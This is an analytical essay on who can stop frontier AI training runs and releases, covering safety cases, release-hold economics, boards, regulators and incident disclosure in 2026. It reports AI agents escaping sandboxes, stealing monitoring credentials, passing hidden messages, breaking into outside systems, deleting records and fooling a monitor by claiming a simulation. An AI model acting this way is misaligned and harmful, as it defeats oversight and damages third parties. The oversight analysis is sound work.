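According to thezvi, OpenAI's guidelines cover training tasks, model alignment, containment and monitoring. Developers should study earlier runs and replay past failures to see whether new checks would have caught them. They should avoid training on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide its intentions. Staff should also hold a "pre-mortem", where they imagine the run has gone wrong and explain how. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would all have to approve the run.

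At its simplest, a safety case divides one large claim into smaller ones that people can check. A developer might argue that a run won't harm anyone outside the company because:

1. the agent can't reach the internet;
2. if it does, monitoring will notice quickly;
3. once monitoring notices, the run will stop before the agent does damage.

In OpenAI's September incident, claim 1 proved false and claim 2 held up, but the automatic stop failed, so claim 3 was weak at best. If OpenAI had written this safety case beforehand, someone could have asked when staff had last tested the automatic stop. Safety cases are useful largely because they expose such gaps while there is still time to fix them.

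The arithmetic in a safety case can mislead. Suppose each of the three barriers fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in only

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one case in a thousand. But if a single cause disables all of them, the figure could be as high as one in ten. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained the monitoring tool's own credentials during an intrusion, so the containment and the monitoring were not fully independent.

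A safety case also can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. This is the main concern in the newsletter about OpenAI's approach, since a long list of known risks can look complete when it isn't. OpenAI's guidelines also tell developers to watch for models that behave better when they recognise a test, but developers may still miss this behaviour.

Older industries have produced bad safety cases too. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its makers and the Ministry of Defence had completed its safety case the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that caused the fire. The people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case as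 paperwork. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it writes the safety case after deciding to continue the run.

### Challenger and the burden of proof

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA to postpone the next morning's launch of Challenger. Rubber rings sealed the joints in the boosters, and the engineers feared that cold weather would stiffen the rubber and let hot gas escape. They recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the seals on the coldest previous flight, and the forecast for that night was well below freezing.

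NASA managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers conferred privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into flight, and all seven people on board died.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that they had been expected to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". In earlier reviews, he said, the burden had been to prove that it was safe. The engineers couldn't prove it was unsafe because nobody had flown a shuttle in such cold. If NASA had instead required proof that the seals would work, the same lack of data would have stopped the launch.

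Better evidence was available, but nobody presented it that evening. The discussion focused on the flights with damaged seals, which had occurred in both cool and warm weather. The commission's 1986 report also included the undamaged flights. Heat had damaged the seals on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. People have a reason to make that comparison if they must show that a launch is safe, but not if they want to launch and need only find weaknesses in someone else's warning.

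The same reasoning applies to a new AI model. Evidence about its newest abilities will usually be thin, so the outcome often depends on who bears the burden of proof. That should generally be whoever wants to proceed, because a developer can release a model later but may be unable to undo the harm from releasing it too soon. OpenAI followed this approach in August when it tightened its controls on Astra without waiting for proof.

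A developer can't prove that a model is perfectly safe. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic argued that if every isolated jailbreak led to a withdrawal, companies could hardly release frontier models. Anyone who demands proof of safety needs to say what proof would be enough. Thiokol's engineers did this by naming a minimum temperature, so NASA would have known when it could launch.

### When a delay is worth its cost

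Developers have not published the figures needed to calculate what a release hold costs per day, so the following example uses invented ones. Suppose that a 14-day hold costs a developer $20 million a day:

14 × $20 million = $280 million.

If the hold might avert a harm of $10 billion, it breaks even when the chance of averting that harm is

$280 million / $10 billion = 2.8%.

The hold is worth its cost if it has more than a 2.8% chance of preventing the harm. That chance is lower than the chance that an immediate release causes the harm. If an immediate release had a 5% chance of causing it, the hold would have to remove more than 56% of that risk.

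The break-even point also depends on whose losses are counted, because much of the harm from a cyberattack would fall on outsiders. If the developer expected to pay for only a tenth of the $10 billion, its own break-even point would be 28%, and it might refuse a hold that was clearly worthwhile when everyone's losses were counted.

The figure of $20 million a day could be too high, because some customers will pay for the older model in the meantime and others will buy the new one two weeks later. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it lost only the extra income that the model would have earned over GPT-6 Astra.

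Rivals can raise the cost of a hold. If some customers switch to a competitor during the hold and the developer loses another $120 million, the total cost rises to $400 million and the break-even chance to 4%. If there is also a 50% chance that a rival's equally dangerous model will cause the same harm anyway, the hold averts the harm only half as often, and the break-even chance doubles to 8%. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post uses similar reasoning to defend Anthropic's reluctance to stop alone, arguing that the overall danger may grow if a careful developer drops out and a less careful one takes its place.

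A developer's lead therefore affects what a hold costs. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In September, thezvi suggested that because Anthropic's newest model was already ahead, the company could hold back its next large models until the end of the year unless a rival caught up.

Users bear costs that don't appear in the developer's accounts. If they would have gained $30 million a day from the new model, beyond what they paid for it, a 14-day hold costs them $420 million. Adding the developer's $280 million brings the total to $700 million and raises the break-even chance to 7%. A limited release that preserves half of the income and half of the benefits would cut the cost to $350 million and the break-even chance to 3.5%, provided that it keeps out the people who would do the harm.

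A release hold doesn't help if the developer wastes the time. A model with a 5% chance of causing a disaster today has about the same chance in two weeks if nobody has improved the model, its safeguards or the systems it might attack. Amodei acknowledged this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". A developer can make its use of the time easier to judge by publishing the work it plans to finish when a hold starts and reporting which parts it completed when the hold ends.

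The stock market doesn't provide a better estimate of the cost. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delays, WPXI reports, but investors had known about the pretraining delay since October. A major share index was also adding the company that day, so funds that track the index had to buy the stock.

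## Boards, outside evaluators and governments with power to stop

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but company managers made nearly all the other decisions to hold or pause a model that year. A chief executive who wants to wait, as Amodei did in November, can usually do so, but somebody else needs the power to overrule a chief executive who wants to go ahead with a model that others think is unsafe.

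### OpenAI's advisers and board

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence about a model's dangers and safeguards and recommends what to do. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive can reject the group's recommendation, and the board can reverse his decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand the reports it needs to judge whether the board should reverse it.

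That committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. According to her statement, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even for a model that meets the company's own risk thresholds. She mentions releases but not training runs, so the committee's power over a run is less certain.

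OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* promises a written record of why the company considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what could change that judgement. A director with this record can check whether any of those conditions has occurred, which is much easier than assessing the whole model. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversees severe risks for EU purposes. Material changes to the framework go to both this board and the committee "for oversight", so it is unclear whether either can refuse a change.

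OpenAI's board used a much blunter power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The episode suggests that dismissing a popular chief executive is a poor way to stop a release, although the dispute wasn't about releasing a particular model. A power to halt a single release is easier to use because nobody has to lose their job.

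### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer both had to agree that a model was safe enough to deploy. Before deploying it, they had to show their decision and the evidence to the board and an independent trust, but they did not need either body's approval. Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, relies more on published risk reports, so the details of this procedure may have changed.

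In October 2024, Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, one of its seven co-founders. A founder knows the company well and is hard to ignore, but also has a stake in its commercial success. Kaplan held about 242 million shares at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it divided control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The founders' company holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of some directors. The trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, holds another special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly.

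To stop a release that Amodei supported, the trust would have to persuade the directors it had chosen, or replace them with people willing to give him an order or dismiss him. That might work in a dispute lasting months, but a company can release a model in a day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also reads the company's prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He sees the trust as a body for good corporate governance, without a particular focus on AI safety.

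The members of the safety and risk committee on Anthropic's board are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Both come from outside the company, so they depend heavily on what its staff tell them. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the committee that handles board nominations. Stock exchange rules usually require independent directors to handle nominations, but they exempt Anthropic because the trust controls its board.

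The founders' votes also protect a chief executive who wants to delay a release. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it spends billions of dollars. If investors lose patience, they can sell their shares, but they can't outvote the founders to force a release.

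As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects. Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue to enforce this duty, so the operator of a website that an Anthropic model had attacked could not use that duty to make the board stop a run.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
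|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or someone he designates | The board; its safety committee can halt a release |
| Anthropic | Safety staff, through reports on the model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under version 2.2 | The board, most of whose members the trust can replace |

### What embedded evaluators can do

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company but for an outside organisation. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators and give them employee-like access. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has said it will host them without waiting for a law or for its rivals, but it regards other ways of slowing development as useful only if the whole industry adopts them.

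Employee-like access could let an evaluator read incident reports and discussions during a run. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research reached OpenAI only after the break-in. An evaluator already there on 27 June might have learned that agents were leaving each other messages, and could have told the company's leaders, who apparently didn't know. But "employee-like" is vague. Developers hide their most sensitive projects from most employees, so an evaluator with an ordinary engineer's access could miss the runs that matter most.

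Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators assess the company's safety practices and can report dangers, but only regulators can block a model. If METR and Redwood Research had had a say over OpenAI's restarts, they could have insisted on checking the repairs to its monitoring first.

Resident inspectors in other industries have different powers. Under US Department of Agriculture rules, an inspector in a slaughterhouse can stop the production line, and the company can appeal to the inspector's supervisor. Inspectors who can only report problems are still useful if they report to someone who can order a stop. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants, but the agency itself orders shutdowns. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

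An AI evaluator who had to decide whether a model was "too dangerous" would have much less to base the decision on than a meat inspector, who can compare a carcass with a written standard. A narrower power seems workable now. The evaluator could stop a run when an agent crosses a boundary that the company agreed to in advance, such as going online without permission.

### Public powers in December 2026

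| Power | Status | Can it stop a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce it against general-purpose models since August 2026 | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No, but the state can fine a developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No, but the state can fine a developer |
| US export controls | In force; the government used them in June 2026 | Yes, by restricting who may have a model |
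| Federal pre-release review | Voluntary | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in committee | It would, for some models on sale |

The European Commission has the clearest power. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can request that a developer restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents and test the model itself. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, but the Commission can move faster in an emergency.

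This power covers models on the market. The Act largely excludes research, testing and development before a model is put on the market, so the Commission probably could not have used this power to stop the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that California and New York require large developers to publish their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and to follow them. In California, a company that ignores its own published conditions for halting could therefore face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The state requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to hire an auditor. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Illinois also has a frontier safety law.

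China requires providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. But Zhang and colleagues point out that Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. A government can therefore have strong power to stop releases without using it to look for the dangers that worry frontier developers.

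A US federal order from the start of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and the government gets no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

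Events that month made the review look less voluntary. On 12 June the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By the end of the month, OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. When the Department of Commerce lifted its controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). A company that has just seen a rival lose its main product may find it hard to refuse a government request, whatever the order says about approval.

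The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it can't be enforced in court, although President Trump called it "morally binding". The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the committee receives reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems. None of the four commitments specifies who may halt a training run or a release.

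On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also agreed to "aim" to have the board committee review their compliance by that date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees for safety, so this last commitment may change little at either company.

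The accord could still have some legal effect. The law firm Arnold & Porter suggests in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments like this one can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including companies that didn't sign. A court might ask a developer why it had no outside auditor when its main rivals had all promised to hire one.

### Proposals for a stronger veto

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the US government a shutdown power designed for AI. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security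 could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Department of Commerce and intelligence officials.

The bill probably would not have covered the event that prompted it. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, it applies to systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, but the break-in began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The bill also covers a system only if it cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, where an operator offers it to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue condition would exempt a new model during its first months on sale, when people know least about it.

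In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Amodei's proposal goes further by letting regulators block training and internal use as well as commercial release. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. The proposal would cover the stages at which OpenAI's agents escaped in July and September. Officials would also have to judge a model that is still changing, using evidence that the developer mostly controls.

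Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to submit to review by independent verification organisations. The original version would also have barred states from imposing new audit duties. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking it in November so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the original version passes, developers could face less outside scrutiny than states would have required.

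The size of the penalty affects whether a power to stop works. Take a developer that loses $20 million for every day it holds a release, as in the earlier example, and suppose its annual revenue is $40 billion. California's maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, equals 72 minutes of delay. The EU's maximum would be

0.03 × $40 billion = $1.2 billion,

or 60 days of delay. Under the Kill Switch Act, a developer that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day, which would only cancel what this developer gained by staying on the market.

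Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that companies would meet the government's minimum and stop competing on safety. He also doubts that officials could use the Kill Switch Act quickly enough, as he told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). His first objection applies more to a fixed list of safeguards than to a power to stop, since a company can't satisfy a shutdown order by complying with only part of it, but his doubt about speed is harder to answer.

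### Whether outsiders make better decisions

People who don't profit from a release should find it easier to oppose, but an outsider may still depend on the company for fees or access. Under the accord, each developer hires its own auditor, so a strict auditor could lose the contract to a lenient one. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method.

An experiment in India shows how much it can matter who chooses and pays an auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, studied factories in Gujarat that chose and paid the firms auditing their pollution. These auditors reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true share was about 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked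 some of their measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Rechecking an AI audit is harder than remeasuring a factory's emissions, but it would be fairly easy to assign AI auditors at random and pay them from a central fund.

Outsiders usually know less than insiders about what a run is doing, although knowing more didn't help OpenAI's own leaders in July. Officials may also act on evidence they don't share, as they did with Fable 5. The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger and had no agreed way to settle it.

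Outsiders' slowness is a serious weakness during an incident. The agents in July were sharing stolen credentials within half an hour, but under the Kill Switch Act a company would have 15 days to report an incident. Even if the law had covered the July break-in and the reporting period had started on the first day, the report would not have been due until 13 days after the attack ended. Monitoring software and on-call staff have to be the ones to stop a dangerous run, with something like OpenAI's 30-minute rule. Outsiders are much more useful for release decisions, which can take weeks, as both Astra decisions did, and for restarts, which can wait a few days.

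Governments can also stop or allow a model for political reasons. In June, Altman accepted the need for extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Lutnick, who oversaw the controls on Fable 5, presented their removal as a way to strengthen American leadership in AI. An official with that goal may hesitate to hold back the country's best model.

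Boards are open to political pressure too. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia's board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring back its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, but reinstated him by 23 November after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. That dispute wasn't about AI safety, but officials could put the same kind of pressure on a board that was holding up a model the government wanted.

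A public veto can still be worthwhile, because managers also have reasons to make the wrong decision. But these problems mean that the procedure for using a veto matters as much as the power itself. While complying with the June order, Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Published reasons and a right of appeal would make it harder to stop a model for reasons unrelated to safety.

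### When each party waits for another

Suppose an embedded evaluator notices on a Friday that an agent in training has found a way onto the internet. The evaluator can only report it, and tells the company's safety advisers, who start preparing a recommendation. The chief executive waits for their advice, and the board's committee waits for his decision because its job is to review decisions. The European Commission has no power over a model that isn't on the market. The run is still going on Monday, although everyone has done their job. A 30-minute rule would prevent this, but only if the evaluator's report counts as an alarm.

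Overlapping powers can also save time if each party may act alone. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, the second crash of that model in five months. China's regulator didn't need American agreement, so it could protect passengers there by grounding the aircraft the next day. The EU's regulator grounded it on 12 March. The US regulator still saw no basis for doing so that day, but grounded it on 13 March.

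Whether extra parties help depends on how much each one relies on the others. Suppose a single body with stop authority would act in 60% of real emergencies. If four bodies had that authority and each still acted 60% of the time, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one acted would be

1 − 0.4^4 ≈ 97%.

But if each assumed that another would deal with it, and so acted only 15% of the time, the chance would be

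1 − 0.85^4 ≈ 48%,

which is worse than having one body. In this example, four are better than one only if each acts more than about 20% of the time.

A clear order of authority reduces the temptation to wait by giving each decision an owner, a deadline and a default. It might look like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | If nobody acts in time |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a run | Any on-call engineer, or an evaluator who sees an agreed boundary crossed | Software stops it after 30 minutes |
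| Restart a run | Research lead and head of safety together, after telling the evaluator | It stays stopped |
| Release a model | Chief executive, after written advice | It stays unreleased |
| Overrule a release | Board committee, within three days of receiving the decision and before launch | The chief executive's decision stands |
| Withdraw a model from the market | Regulator, with published reasons | It stays on sale |

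The order also has to cover disagreements. An instruction to stop should outrank an instruction to continue until the person with restart authority has reviewed the evidence. Otherwise a manager could restart a run ten minutes after an engineer stops it. Each role needs a deputy, and no one should hold two roles that are meant to check each other. For example, an officer who approves a release as a manager should not also review it for the board.

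A rule that favours stopping gives a lot of power to anyone who is too cautious or has another motive. Inside a company, this does limited damage because the decision to restart can follow within hours. A government's order can last much longer, so it should expire after a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, unless officials renew it and publish their reasons. The order against Fable 5 lasted about 18 days, so under that rule the government would have had to explain the danger publicly or let the model return about four days earlier.

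## Why better controls expose more incidents

Boards, regulators and on-call engineers can act only on problems that somebody has noticed, and better monitoring brings more problems to their attention. It can also make a careful developer look reckless, because the number of known incidents depends on how closely the developer monitors its models as well as on how often they misbehave.

Suppose a developer has 20 real incidents in a year and detects 10% of them. On average, it knows about

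20 × 0.10 = 2.

The next year it tightens its sandboxes, so the real number falls to 12, and improves its monitoring, so it detects 60%. It now knows about

12 × 0.60 = 7.2.

The developer's record looks more than three times worse, although it had 40% fewer incidents and the number it missed fell from 18 to about 5. The drop in missed incidents is the more important change, because nobody can fix an incident's cause or warn its victims until someone finds it.

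Better detection can't explain every increase. If the developer had detected 60% of incidents in both years, the same rise from 2 to 7 would mean that real incidents had gone up from about 3 to 12. An outsider who sees only the two counts can't tell whether detection improved or incidents became more frequent.

### What to publish beside the count

A useful report gives the number of runs searched, the method and the period. The number of runs matters most when the search finds nothing. If 5% of a developer's runs broke the rules, a perfect search of 50 runs would still miss the problem

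0.95^50 ≈ 8%

of the time.

The method determines what share of the incidents a search will find. A developer can estimate that share by having two teams search the same runs separately. Suppose one team finds six incidents, the other finds five, and four are on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's six, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the incidents, the total is

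5 / (2/3) = 7.5.

The teams found seven incidents between them, so they may have missed one. But this estimate is too low if both teams overlook the same kinds of incident, which is likely if they use the same software.

Anthropic has published more than most developers about how it searched. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic started looking for similar cases in its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. They found three incidents in six runs, and in each incident Claude had broken into a different organisation. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran within about an hour. The post doesn't give the dates the runs cover,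 so outsiders can't calculate the number of incidents per month.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. The first search had missed it because it left out a set of transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

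The wider search is good evidence that Anthropic hasn't missed many serious cases, but it is weaker evidence than the figure of 481 million suggests. The staff who designed the search already knew about the four incidents, so finding them again was an easy test. The search also relied on Claude to review Claude's own transcripts. When Anthropic tested a separate monitor on the July incidents, the monitor concluded from Mythos 5's written reasoning that the attack was only a simulation. A reviewer with the same weakness would miss similar cases however many transcripts it read.

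The fourth incident also revealed a fault in the test. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for giving up didn't work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. It tried to give up seven more times, and during the same run it also broke into an outside party's machine. A developer that never read the transcript might not have learned of the fault.

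Incident counts also depend on what is counted. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking test 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, which tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. AISI calls the whole episode one incident, so someone could accurately report 1 incident, 10 runs or 19 actions.

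AISI's ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, while Anthropic's six out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. These rates can't be compared because AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, whereas Anthropic was looking for runs in which access had been a mistake. AISI's runs also affected each other, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents used. The 8% average is itself misleading, since Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44.

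Giving each model the same test is a better way to find out whether models are improving than counting incidents. Anthropic built a simulation based on Mythos 5's attack. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The number of runs and the chance of noticing misbehaviour are the same for every model, so better monitoring can't inflate the later figure. But the models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the percentages may not apply to real systems.

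### How the cases of 2026 came to light

| Case | When it happened | How the developer or tester learned of it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | Its own search, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Its own staff, August | 9 September |
| AISI's test | 25–28 July | Its network monitoring, 28 July | 4 August |
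| Google's three break-ins | May | The testing firm Irregular, end of July | 18 September |

In May, Google's Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a test, guessing a password in one case and using credentials from public code repositories in the other two. Google says the model stopped each time once it identified the systems as real. Until the middle of September, Google was one of the few AI companies that had not disclosed a security lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*), so a comparison of public records would have ranked it ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic.

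Irregular, which ran the test, alerted Google at the end of July, and Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). But Google says it detected the incidents in July and opened an investigation, as The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports. On either account, Google had known for at least seven weeks when it confirmed the story, and it had informed the three companies by then.

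Google argued that the break-ins did not warrant public disclosure because they caused no harm, and compared them to a bug bounty, in which a company rewards outsiders for finding its security flaws. The comparison is poor, because a company running a bug bounty has invited people to look. Google also failed to consider that other developers may go on running the same faulty test if the first company to discover the problem keeps quiet. Irregular was involved in similar cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all of which disclosed theirs before Google did, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

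Each disclosure that summer seems to have led to the next. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, and on 27 July Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. Irregular contacted Google within days, probably because it now knew what to look for. Without OpenAI's announcement, the May break-ins might still be unknown.

Self-review can find cases that nobody else would notice. The two victims Anthropic initially managed to reach had not detected the attacks. The weakness of self-review is that the company decides what to search for and what to publish.

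AISI, an outside tester with no product to protect, admitted that its own setup had contributed to the incident, partly because it wasn't monitoring the test as it ran. It caught the agents because its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July and might have continued if they hadn't used Tor.

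But outside testers need the developer's permission to test a model before release. In September, the Financial Times revealed that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The magazine does not link this decision to AISI's incident report, and the two may be unrelated. Still, a tester that depends on permission has to wonder whether the developer will deny it access to the next model if it publishes a bad result.

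Victims have the strongest reason to disclose an attack, and Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into before OpenAI knew it was responsible. But victims can report only the attacks they notice, and they may not be able to tell that an AI carried them out.

The press is most useful when a company knows about an incident and has chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had taken over a German wiki until Reuters reported it, according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. A group called Nightingale Collective had found about 18,000 of the agents' public posts. Journalists and outside researchers would have had much more trouble discovering a theft of credentials that left no public trace.

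### What disclosure costs

The AI Kill Switch Act and California's lawsuit both followed OpenAI's disclosure of its role in the Hugging Face break-in. According to Hindustan Times, the break-ins prompted Amodei to call for the whole industry to slow down. When Google's case came out, Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, rejected Google's reassurances and said models were "doing actual cyberattacks".

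Some of these costs came from the incidents themselves. Hugging Face had already announced its break-in, so OpenAI could not have avoided attention for long. But the victims of Anthropic's incidents hadn't noticed anything, so Anthropic could probably have escaped criticism by not looking for the incidents. California could cite only incidents that somebody had found.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the temptation can be. Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a company $5 million in legal fees and lost business. If the company stays silent, there is a 20% chance that someone exposes it, which would cost $15 million. The expected cost of silence is

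0.20 × $15 million = $3 million,

so silence is cheaper. Disclosure becomes the cheaper choice only when the chance of exposure is more than one in three. Not looking is more tempting still, because the company can then truthfully say that it knows of no incidents.

This calculation leaves out the people whose systems the agents entered. In June, OpenAI's agents misused the websites of Australian agencies, including the portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in mid-August, but the agencies heard about it only between 10 and 24 September, about four to six weeks later and at least ten weeks after the misuse.

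During those weeks, the portal's operators had no particular reason to check whether someone else was getting in the same way. By September, they may also have deleted some of the server records showing what the agents did, since many organisations keep them only for a limited time. The harm seems to have been small, because the only confirmed unauthorised access was to statistics. If the agents had accessed patients' records, the same delay would have left those patients unaware for more than two months.

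OpenAI had many cases to sort through and eventually notified more than 100 organisations, but it could have sent a short warning in August and a full explanation later. Anthropic contacted its three victims three days after identifying the incidents, although it could not immediately reach one of them.

Reports published quickly can also be wrong or incomplete. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation after a longer investigation, and now thinks that its models tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real and were reckless in pursuing the task. Anthropic also reported in July that Opus 4.7 had gained access to a company's database, then added in its September assessment that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted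 records. A first notice should therefore describe what happened and leave the cause for later.

### Reporting rules and when the clock starts

After the wiki incident, OpenAI said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. It published a reporting framework on 16 September, along with six examples of misbehaviour it had not disclosed before. Anthropic has promised regular publication with clear criteria. Both companies wrote their own criteria and can change them. The law sets some firmer deadlines:

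| Rule | Deadline for reporting to the authorities | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident |
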